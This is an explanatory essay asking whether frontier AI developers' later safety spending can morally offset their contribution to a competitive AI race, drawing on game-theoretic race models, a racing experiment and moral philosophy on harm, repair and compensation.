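# Whether later safety investment can offset contributing to a competitive AI race

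## What does it mean to offset a contribution to an AI race?

Frontier developers are the handful of companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California law defines the term by computing power. According to the National Law Review's summary, it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The statutory text on Counsel Stack counts later fine-tuning towards that total as well as the original training run. Regulators can check a computing threshold fairly easily, but it does not measure whether a company is ahead of its rivals or behind them. That position matters a good deal in an argument about racing, because a developer at or near the front sets the pace that others try to match.

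Some AI companies describe their own product as dangerous. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the risks include losing control of AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He adds that a commercially driven race to the bottom can make all of these worse. Anthropic still competes at the front of that race, and also spends heavily on safety. Whether the spending can offset the competing is a moral question, and the answer depends on what "offset" means.

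*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a race as a contest in which whoever first reaches a key capability takes an outsized share of the rewards, which are customers, talent, data, and the power to set industry standards. Suppose one company shortens its safety testing to release a model sooner. Its prospects improve and its competitors' prospects worsen, so they shorten their testing too. The companies end up in roughly the same position relative to each other, but with less testing than any of them wanted. Drug companies also compete hard, but they seldom race in this way because regulators reject untested medicines and courts make manufacturers pay for harm. Grey and Segerie found few comparable constraints on AI as of 2025.

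A developer's race contribution is the added risk that it causes by making the competition faster, more crowded or less careful. Even if its own models behave safely, a developer may add to the danger through what competitors do to keep up with it. For example, if a haulage firm starts promising overnight delivery where two days was customary, its rivals may match the promise and put more tired drivers on the roads. The firm's contribution includes the extra crashes of its rivals' lorries, even if its own drivers never crash.

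### What counts as safety investment

Safety investment is money, computing power, staff or time that a developer spends to lower the risks of its own or others' AI. Much of it goes into safeguards on the developer's own models. Anthropic announced a large investment of this kind in November 2026. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, and found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

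Developers also publish safety research, which rivals can then use. They give grants to outsiders. For example, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, support independent research through the AI Safety Fund (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Developers also do policy work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sketches legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators embedded in the companies and limits on the speed of development.

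Different kinds of safety investment should be counted separately. Safeguards on a developer's own models reduce a risk that the developer would otherwise be creating, so they seem more like a basic duty than an offset, much as a haulier must service the brakes on its own lorries. Research that rivals adopt, or grants to independent scientists, can lower risks that come from other companies, so these are more natural candidates for an offset.

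Delaying a training run differs from offsetting because it reduces the developer's contribution to the race, leaving less to offset. Amodei made a similar distinction in September, when he wrote that the risks now call for slower progress in capabilities as well as investment in prevention. It is hard to judge from outside how much a given delay reduces that contribution. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, presented the six-week delay alongside an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and that had reviewed Anthropic's internal data. METR's researchers thought the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, so Anthropic could progress more slowly than it had planned and still be faster than before.

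### Duties and offsets

A negative duty is a duty not to harm others or wrongfully expose them to risk, such as the duty not to drive drunk. That duty binds every driver all the time, and a driver who keeps it owes nobody anything further under it. A remedial duty is a duty to put things right, and it arises only for someone who has caused or contributed to a wrong. For example, a driver who carelessly backs into a parked car owes the owner a note and the cost of the repair.

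A moral offset is a separate beneficial act meant to make an otherwise wrongful act permissible. A familiar example is someone who eats meat, believes factory farming is cruel, and donates to groups that campaign against it. The donation becomes an offset when the donor claims that it makes it permissible to eat meat.

Some users of AI already do this on a small scale. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, a subscriber who expected to pay OpenAI $480 over two years decided to give $240 to each of two organisations that work on AI risk, GovAI and MIRI. *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* goes further and tries to calculate the right amount. The reasoning behind it is that a subscription raises an AI company's revenue, that revenue raises the company's valuation, and that a higher valuation lets the company raise and spend more on building powerful systems.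 The donation that cancels the harm is then

donation = subscription × (valuation per dollar of revenue) × (spending per dollar of valuation) ÷ (all frontier companies' spending) × (cost of offsetting all the harm those companies do).

The post's central guess is that a dollar of revenue adds $7 of valuation, and that companies raise between 5% and 20% of their valuation. It estimates the industry's 2026 spending at $66 billion. It assumes that offsetting everything would cost 10 to 100 times the AI safety community's present budget, which it puts at $30 million to $100 million a year. With middling values of 10% and $3 billion, a dollar of subscription leads to 70 cents of extra spending, and offsetting that takes a donation of about 3 cents. The full model, which uses the whole range of guesses, gives a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents. The mean is higher because of a small chance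 of very great harm.

These figures are uncertain. The post's writer concedes that nobody knows the cost of offsetting the industry's harm, and that the model assumes money alone can make AI safe, which the writer thinks is clearly false. Even if the figure were exact, a subscriber would know only how much to give, not whether giving it makes the subscription permissible. The writer resolved to donate a dollar for every dollar spent on Anthropic's Claude while remaining undecided about whether moral offsetting makes sense at all.

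### Four claims that people run together

Disputes about the developers themselves involve the same uncertainty. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an October 2026 blog post by thezvi, reports an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic. Calvin had listed conduct that looked to him like racing: an in-house chip team, $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy internal spending on speeding up AI research, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including its support for California's frontier law, strict filtering of biological content, the delayed release of a model called Mythos, and a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

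Both lists are relevant to what sort of company Anthropic is. But even if everyone agreed that Amodei's list outweighed Calvin's, they might draw any of four different conclusions.

One claim is that a developer that offsets its contribution to the race has done no wrong. This is the offsetting claim in the strict sense. It holds that the safety work changes the moral standing of the racing, so a company that does both has kept its negative duty not to cause harm. If this is true, a developer is permitted to plan in advance to race now and fund safety later, and to do the same again next year on the same terms.

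A developer might instead admit that it did wrong and argue that its later safety work fulfilled a duty to make amends. If a driver dents a car door and pays for the repair, the owner may have no complaint left, but the payment doesn't mean the driver was entitled to hit the car or may hit another. Arguing for amends therefore concedes that the original contribution was wrong, which the offsetting claim denies.

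Another claim is that the developer did wrong but deserves less blame. Pressure, ignorance or good faith can reduce an agent's blame without repairing any harm. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,386 employees of frontier companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". It asks the American government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. Such pressure is a serious reason to blame a company less. A large safety budget may also reduce blame, as a sign that the company means what it says about danger. Neither reduces the added risk or shows that the company was entitled to add it.

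Finally, a developer may say that racing was the least bad option from the start because, if it had stayed out, a more reckless developer would have led. This lesser-evil justification depends on the alternatives at the time of the choice. If it holds, the developer had no wrong to offset. Safety work can still support the argument as part of what made this developer the better leader, but a programme that nobody foresaw when the developer entered the race cannot be the reason entering was right.

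Amodei's case for Anthropic comes nearest to this last claim. He writes in the November essay that by building carefully, publishing its methods and pressing for regulation, the company could lower the overall risk from AI below what it would be if Anthropic did not exist. He calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which good practice attracts staff and customers and so pushes competitors to copy it. He concedes that the mechanism works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, and that it draws others into both races. He also thinks that even the best current safety practice is woefully inadequate, and on that view, spreading it is not worth accelerating the field.

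The distinctions matter for complaints as well as defences. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports on two employees who left Anthropic within weeks of each other in 2026. Jon Benton warned about AI companies "underinvesting in safety", and Jacob Coxon warned that Anthropic and its competitors were racing to build systems they "may not be able to control". More safety spending would at least partly answer Benton's complaint. It would answer Coxon's only if it brought those systems under control, or if such spending can make the racing permissible.

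### Developer D

People disagree about the numbers for real companies, so a hypothetical one makes it easier to isolate the moral question. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without Developer D. When D enters the race, rivals hurry, testing decreases, and the chance rises to 12%. D becomes rich and later sets up a safety programme that lowers the chance by 2 percentage points, back to 10%. No catastrophe happens in the meantime.

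California's law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Grey and Segerie reserve the term for events that affect something like a tenth of humanity, or roughly 800 million people. D uses the larger meaning here, so a rise of 2 percentage points in the probability of catastrophe adds about 16 million expected victims, and the later programme lowers the expected number by the same amount.

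The figures are chosen to focus on the offsetting claim. D cannot argue that racing was the least bad option, because the risk would have been 10% if it had stayed out, and D has never brought it below that. (D could argue this if a more reckless company would have taken its place and pushed the risk to 14%, but that is a different case.) D might ask for less blame, and perhaps deserve it, for reasons unrelated to the percentages. It might also say that it did wrong and has now put things right. D's chief executive would most like to make a stronger claim, that the world is exactly as safe as if the company had never existed, so nobody has grounds for complaint.

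The total supports the chief executive if what matters about adding risk is how much there is in the end, because D has added none. But D raised the danger to everyone without asking them, before it had done anything to lower it and when the programme was at most an intention. The 2 points it later removed may also have come from a different source of danger from the 2 points it added, and the two sources may threaten different people. The arithmetic is the same whichever of these considerations should prevail, so it can't settle whether D acted wrongly.

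## How does one developer make an AI race more dangerous?

When Developer D entered the race, the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 10% to 12%. D gave the other companies one more competitor, and if its models were good, it also raised the pace at the frontier. It may have frightened rivals into hurrying, attracted money to the whole industry, or ended a restraint the others had observed. One strong model release can have most of these effects at once, but they work in different ways, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

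### Adding a competitor

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model on which later formal work on AI races builds. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, which it does with probability 1 − s. Otherwise, it works.

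A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose a safety level of 1/2, each wins half the time. If one team then reduced its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning would rise by 0.01. Winning is worth 1/2 to it because its AI avoids disaster half the time, so it would gain 0.005. But it would also lose 0.005, because its AI would be 0.01 more likely to cause a disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team wants to change its safety level. In this Nash equilibrium, the chance of disaster is 1/2.

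Then a third team joins. Each team now wins only a third of the time, so reducing safety by 0.01 costs it 0.0033, while the gain is still 0.005. All three teams therefore reduce their safety until it reaches 1/3, where the gain has also fallen to 0.0033. The chance of disaster is now 2/3. In general, for n teams,

risk of disaster = 1 − μ/(en),

or zero if μ is at least as large as en.

The third team added about 17 percentage points of risk, though it was no more reckless than the others. If all three had stayed at a safety level of 1/2, the risk would also have stayed at 1/2, so the whole increase comes from the extra pressure to cut corners.

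How much an extra team increases the risk depends heavily on the inputs. With an enmity of 1/2, two teams take full precautions, and adding a third raises the risk by 33 percentage points. With an enmity of 1 and a μ of 3, capability matters so much more than corner-cutting that three teams still take full precautions, so the third adds no risk. Extra teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With a μ of 6 and an enmity of 1, the risk falls from 3.7% with two teams to 3.1% with three.

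The model also assumes that every team gets a payoff of zero after a disaster, whoever caused it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) singles out this assumption as important. A company that expected to survive a disaster, whether a rival's or its own, would have less reason to be careful than the teams in the model.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result in a different way. In their model, firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

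They also find that above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so if others are racing, it may as well join and hope to win. On this account, a company can sincerely believe the race is dangerous and still join it, though that doesn't settle whether joining is justified.

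The result about the number of firms assumes a fixed pool of resources, so it fits a case in which D draws its staff and rented computers from existing companies. If D brings in money that would otherwise have gone into housing or shipping, the pool grows as well as being split among more firms, and the result does not directly apply.

### Raising the pace at the frontier

Leading AI companies can mostly ignore a new competitor with mediocre models, but a competitor at the frontier gives them more to lose by waiting. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much this speeds up AI development. Gan's model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A company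 that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys what every company has at stake.

Gan then asks how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab would accept it. He measures danger by cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk over the period. If one rule binds all the labs, the prize goes to one of them at any speed, so the only cost of delay is waiting longer for the profits. At a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a delay is worthwhile if it lowers cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. For a lab that is racing, the hurdle is

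Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the total value at stake. Gan uses three labs, an r of 0.25%, a κ of 0.075 and a π of 0.5. The first term is then 0.75%, because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds. The second is 7.5%, because each month of delay improves the rivals' odds of winning. The hurdle comes to about 8.3% a month, or 33 times what it would be under a common rule.

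Gan assumes that three racing labs would get through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. He takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets κ so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The model calculates that the same labs would take 69 months if they acted together under a common rule, which would lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

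The excess risk from racing therefore depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25% instead of 75%, the gap in risk between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed racing speed. Gan reports that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, which is presumably riskier. The calculation gives good reason to think that competing labs go too fast for their own joint interests, but much weaker support for any particular estimate of the excess risk.

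### Making rivals afraid of falling behind

These models assume that companies work out what would benefit them and do it. Experiments can test whether people react to a rival this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied 338 people who played a racing game online in pairs.

Each player ran an imaginary technology company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's risk of a setback, which wiped out the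 earnings of a player who won or tied. Someone who chose Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk would help predict their choices. They found no support for either prediction. They then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 decisions players made after the first round.

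The clearest finding was that players copied their rivals. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, one version of the analysis found that each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, a result that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). The result was not significant in a version that left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimates show slightly more Unsafe choices when they were ahead.

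A game like this can show that people will match a rival's risky behaviour even when it endangers their own winnings. That makes it more believable that D's rivals would hurry because D had hurried, but the game can't show by how much. Companies have boards, regulators and months to decide, and some have employees who resign in protest. Every player in the experiment had a rival, so there was no comparison group without competition. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. That might make company executives more careful, or less careful because they would bear so little of the harm.

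Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading the pattern as cause and effect. Each choice in the game depended on everything that happened before it, so two players may have drifted into Unsafe play together without either player's last move causing the other's.

### Drawing in capital

A developer's success also affects investors outside the race. As AI improves, they put more money into AI companies and the research behind their chips, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). The donation calculation for chatbot subscribers traced how a company's revenue raises its valuation and then its spending. An impressive model may also raise the valuations and spending of competing companies, because investors who see that one company can build such a model will expect others to build one too.

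Governments may respond as well. Rendall and colleagues are mainly concerned with the United States and China, each of which may fear that the other will overtake it. They note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. They do not think China is yet trying to race to superintelligence, and they worry that American efforts could provoke it to start. If they are right, a company that helps persuade the US government that a race is under way could add to the danger far beyond its own industry. However, nobody has measured how much any one company's products contribute to such decisions.

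In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the critical number, firms spend enough of the extra money on safety to make a catastrophe less likely when AGI arrives, while above it the extra money makes one more likely. The capital that D attracts could therefore reduce this part of the risk in an industry with few firms and increase it in a crowded one.

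### Weakening shared restraint

Companies sometimes hold back because they expect others to hold back too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when such restraint can last without government intervention. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a steady rate, g, which is slower than full speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability, at rate α, and shrink with its rival's, at rate β.

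The outcome depends on how dangerous a sustained race would be, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise in a number called the effective hazard. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that are level with safety will not keep to its pace, because either would do better by racing. If it is above (1 − g)α, even a firm whose rival always races gains by slowing down for a while, so it is not stable for both firms to always race. Between the two values, racing and pacing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

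One of their examples falls in this middle range. It uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, which put the two cut-offs at 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers slowing to the pace of safety until its rival catches up. If the rival will race whatever happens, the leader races too, because racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to it and slowing down is worth 0.3396. If the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, the leader does better to slow down, because the two firms can then stay at a safe pace permanently.

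Firms can sustain such an arrangement by threatening to race. Each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, but if either departs from it, both race from then on. One developer's decision to speed up could then cause a great deal of harm by turning a safe industry into a lasting race. If the effective hazard was below the lower cut-off, however, there was no stable restraint for the developer to break.

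Secrecy can also undermine restraint. Companies have more advanced systems internally than the ones they release. In the model, a longer lag between development and release lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival notices, and in the middle range a long enough lag can make pacing collapse. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about capabilities makes races more dangerous. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if everyone knows everyone's capability. But their teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what a rival does afterwards. Firms that have to keep an agreement over many years need to see whether the other side is keeping it.

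It is less clear that restraint by one company spreads to others. According to UChicago Harris, the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies that competitors should slow down if one firm can credibly commit to doing so. By that reasoning, Calvin was right to include dropped commitments in his list of Anthropic's racing conduct. Gan finds that competitors' response depends on the value of the prize. If one of three labs slows down slightly, the other two also slow down when the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, but they speed up when it is worth less.

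### Measuring one developer's share

A developer's contribution to the danger of an AI race is the difference between the risk with its conduct and the risk without it. People disagree widely about the first risk, and nobody can observe the second because it depends on what rivals would have done otherwise.

Even the models disagree about what to count. For Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends only on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of safety. If one firm is going to race at full speed regardless, a second firm that races alongside it adds no risk. In Gan's model each lab's own systems are dangerous, so a second racer does add risk. His figures for different numbers of racing labs show how much the answer can vary even within one model:

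| Racing labs | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe | Risk added by the last lab to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% | – |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 22 points |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | 6 points |
| 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% | none |

The fifth lab adds no risk because the other four are already going as fast as the model allows (labs in the model always spend 5% of their computing power on safety). The same is true of each of the five labs. If any one of them left, the chance of catastrophe would still be 81%. A company that measures its contribution only by what would happen if it disappeared can therefore conclude that it contributes nothing, even though the five labs together created that risk.

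The table also assumes that, at a given pace, the total danger doesn't depend on the number of labs. Gan also tries the alternative, in which each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, and under that assumption the fifth lab adds risk too.

A developer's contribution to the risk also depends on whether the alternative is its absence or a slower pace. In the three-lab case, one lab's absence would lower the risk from 75% to 53%, a drop of 22 percentage points. If the lab stayed but slowed to the pace of a common rule, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the risk would fall to 57%, a drop of 18 points. That is only 27% of the reduction that would follow if all three labs slowed to that pace.

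These questions are hard to answer in practice. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, critics claimed that the release was bad for "race dynamics" because it would push OpenAI to hurry and neglect safety. Defenders asked what exactly OpenAI would do differently. If it released its next model three months sooner, it would have to save the time on training, product development or testing for dangerous behaviour. Cutting training short would leave it with a worse model to compete with, so it would be more likely to cut one of the other two. Only the cut to testing would worry people concerned about catastrophe, and even then mainly if the habit carried over to later, more dangerous models.

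The defenders doubted that OpenAI would hurry, because Claude 3 was not far ahead of its competitors and Google had already published results for Gemini Ultra. They conceded that OpenAI might have put more of its future staff and computing power into safety if it had had a larger lead. They also made a version of the "Race to the Top" argument. Critics replied that copying inadequate policies would only give the other companies a false sense of security.

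Some people also worried that Anthropic's technical advances would leak, through the product itself or through employees who changed jobs. One defender guessed that this would speed up AI progress by three months at worst.

OpenAI's release dates could not show how it responded to Claude 3. An early release of its next model might have been a response to Google, and OpenAI might have moved people away from safety work even if it released the model on schedule. Its internal plans from before and after Claude 3's release would be much better evidence, but outsiders don't have them. The defence is fairly persuasive for Claude 3 alone, since rivals have little reason to panic over a model that barely leads. It is less persuasive for a policy of staying at the frontier for years, because many small effects on rivals' plans can add up to a large one.

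### Is faster AI harmful on balance?

Some people deny that acceleration is harmful overall. If they are right, a developer that speeds up the race has no net harm to offset. They argue mainly that delay would hurt people who are alive now. If advanced AI leads to cures for major diseases, each year of delay means more deaths that those cures would have prevented.

Developer D's 2 percentage points of risk came to about 16 million expected victims. Roughly 60 million people die worldwide each year. If D's entry brought the cures forward by a year, and the cures saved a third of the people who would otherwise have died in that year, D would have saved about 20 million lives, more than its expected toll.

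That balance depends on how bad the catastrophe is. The figure of 16 million assumes an event that affects a tenth of humanity. If the catastrophe killed everyone, 2 percentage points of risk would amount to about 160 million expected deaths, and even preventing every death for a year would not make up for it. People who also care about future generations will find acceleration even harder to defend, because a good future might last for millions of years, and reaching it slightly sooner matters little compared with a 1% chance of losing it. Supporters of acceleration answer that nobody can predict effects so far ahead, and that the interests of living people deserve weight of their own.

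Another argument for acceleration is that delay would not make AI any safer. In Gan's model, delay reduces risk by giving safety researchers time to learn how to make later systems less dangerous, but it also increases risk by exposing the world to existing dangerous systems for longer. When Gan assumes that safety knowledge does not grow at all, only the second effect remains, and slowing down increases the risk at every pace. Much of the disagreement about acceleration is therefore about how much useful safety research gets done in a month.

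The race models can't show whether acceleration is good overall. Gan's common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff and leaves out the benefits to customers and the losses to everyone else. Even if the benefits outweighed the losses, one could still object that D never asked the people it endangered, and many of them would have died before any cure reached them.

But few frontier developers that fund safety work out of concern about the race can argue that faster AI is better on balance. Amodei, for example, has called for a slowdown, which he would have no reason to do if he believed that. If he is right that AI is advancing too fast, Anthropic's contribution to that speed does harm, though nobody can say how much.

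## Is a duty to repair harm a substitute for the duty not to cause it?

Developer D raised the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points and later lowered it by 2. Its chief executive treats avoiding harm and making up for it as two ways to meet the same obligation, so a company may choose whichever it prefers. A long tradition in moral philosophy treats them as separate duties. On that view, D can fully meet its duty to repair harm and still have failed in its duty not to cause it.

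### Harming and failing to help

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares two people who can each save five lives only if one other person dies. The driver of a runaway tram is heading for five workmen and can steer only onto another track, where one man is working. A judge faces rioters who will kill five hostages unless someone is punished for a crime, and he can save the hostages by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Foot takes it as obvious that the driver should steer towards the one man, yet most people would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

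Foot explains the difference by separating negative duties not to injure people from positive duties to help them. The driver will kill someone whichever way he steers, so he can only do as little injury as possible. The judge can avoid injuring anyone by refusing to frame the man. Framing him would injure one person in order to help five, and the duty to help others is generally weaker than the duty not to injure them. Foot thinks this holds even for the strictest duties to help, so a parent may not commit murder to feed starving children.

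Another of Foot's cases suggests that a company that races is not excused just because it does not aim at a catastrophe. A hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but the process releases lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient, whom nobody can move. The hospital has no use for his death and would be glad if he survived. Foot still thinks that making the gas is quite different from giving a scarce drug to five patients instead of one, because the hospital would be injuring the sixth patient and not just failing to save him.

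Foot does not claim that the rule is absolute, and she leaves open whether one may injure a few people to help a great many. It is also unclear how strictly the rule applies to harm that comes about through other people's decisions, such as D's rivals deciding to cut their testing. She mentions a similar case, in which someone removes an obstacle that was holding back a train of events, but sets it aside. D could argue that it only gave its rivals a motive, and that its duty not to do that is weaker than its duty not to build a dangerous system. That seems reasonable, but D would still have the weaker duty, and it could foresee what its rivals would do.

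Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, discusses what people owe after they have done harm, which Foot does not. He lists several "prima facie" duties, which hold unless a weightier duty conflicts with them. They include a duty not to injure others and a duty of reparation. The duty of reparation rests on a previous wrongful act, so a company that claims to be making amends in Ross's sense concedes that it did wrong.

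Ross was arguing against G. E. Moore's theory that the right act is the one that produces the most good. He objects that, on this theory, other people matter to an agent only as possible beneficiaries, when they may also be people to whom the agent has made a promise. Ross says that if he could do equal good by keeping a promise or by helping someone to whom he had promised nothing, he would not hesitate to keep the promise. By similar reasoning, D could remove exactly as much risk as it added and still have mistreated the people it endangered.

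Moore's theory suits the chief executive's arithmetic much better, but D's position is weak even under that theory. If D could have run its safety programme without racing, the chance of a catastrophe would have fallen to 8%, so racing was the worse choice. Racing and not racing both end at 10% only if D could not have paid for the programme in any other way, and even then racing exposed people to a higher risk in the meantime.

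### What repair leaves undone

In *What is Tort Law For?*, Gardner (2011) explains why breaking one duty should create another. He borrows an example from the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick. A father promises to take his children to the beach today, but one of his students is in serious trouble and only he can help. He breaks the promise for a good reason, but he now ought to take the children tomorrow, although he never promised to.

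Gardner thinks the new duty comes from the reasons behind the old one, a view he calls the continuity thesis. A duty is either fulfilled or not, and the father did not take the children to the beach that day. But he can still partly satisfy the reasons he had for going, such as not disappointing the children. Going the next day would satisfy them best, and if no sunny day is coming soon, he may have to take them to the ice rink instead. The thesis also explains how a duty to refrain from something can give rise to a duty to act. Part of the reason not to injure people is that injuries make their lives worse, so someone who has injured another person can still partly satisfy that reason by paying for medical treatment and lost earnings.

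Gardner argues that breaking a duty and then correcting the breach is never equivalent to keeping it, even when correction is the best available substitute, because some of the original reasons remain unsatisfied. The father was right to help the student, but his children still missed their day at the beach, and he has reason to regret that. Gardner credits Raz with improving his account in *Personal Practical Conflicts* (2004), where Raz tries to explain why merely taking the best of several conflicting options can seem insufficient.

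The continuity thesis also limits what can count as repair. If D had a duty not to raise people's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, lowering that risk comes closest to serving that duty's purpose. A donation to an art museum, however large, would not count as repair.

Gardner does leave D one opening, because he thinks some transactions are wrong only if they go uncorrected. For example, if a bank pays someone else's money into a customer's account by mistake, she does nothing wrong by receiving it, but she does if she keeps it. In such cases, correcting the transaction leaves so little undone that no wrong remains. A race contribution might qualify if it were small and brief, as when a company releases a model, sees its rivals start to hurry, and withdraws the model the next day before anyone has cut a test. The argument is much harder to make for a contribution that exposed the whole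 world to 2 percentage points of risk for years.

### When a permissible act still has a price

People can owe compensation without having done anything wrong. In a well-known example from *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (Feinberg, 1977), a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin, stays for three days, eats the food and burns the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker was justified but still owes the owner for the damage.

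To reconcile these judgements, Feinberg uses a distinction that seems to come from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, according to *The Unwarranted Conclusions Drawn From Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co* (Christie, 2006). If the owner has a right that nobody burn her chairs, anyone who burns them infringes that right, but he violates it only if he also acts wrongly or unjustly. The hiker infringed the owner's rights without violating them. He owes her compensation for the infringement, and if he never paid, he would violate her rights after all.

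The blizzard entitled the hiker to go in, so the case doesn't support offsetting, even though he avoids violating the owner's rights partly by paying. If he had broken in on a mild afternoon because he disliked his tent, he would have had no right to be there, even if he had left the full price of the chairs.

D cannot point to an obvious emergency like the blizzard. A developer that entered the race to keep a more reckless company from leading would be claiming an emergency. It would need evidence about what that company would have done, and the size of the developer's own later safety budget does not provide it.

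Some writers generalize from cases like the hiker's to the rule that people in an emergency may take or destroy others' property as long as they are prepared to pay. They often cite *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.*, a 1910 Minnesota Supreme Court case. A storm trapped the steamship *Reynolds* at a dock, and the crew replaced the mooring ropes whenever they broke. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. The court held that the captain was justified in staying, but that the ship's owners had to pay for the damage.

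Christie thinks the case supports much less than a general duty to pay for damage in emergencies. The two dissenting judges took the majority to accept that the ship's owners would have owed nothing if the first ropes had held. On that reading, the owners were liable because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock.

Christie also rejects both halves of the broader rule. He thinks that someone who destroys property to save a life owes nothing, and that no private person may use up another's property over the owner's objections, even if they pay. Whether an act is permissible and whether it requires payment are separate questions, even if he is wrong about both cases.

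### Paying to cross a boundary

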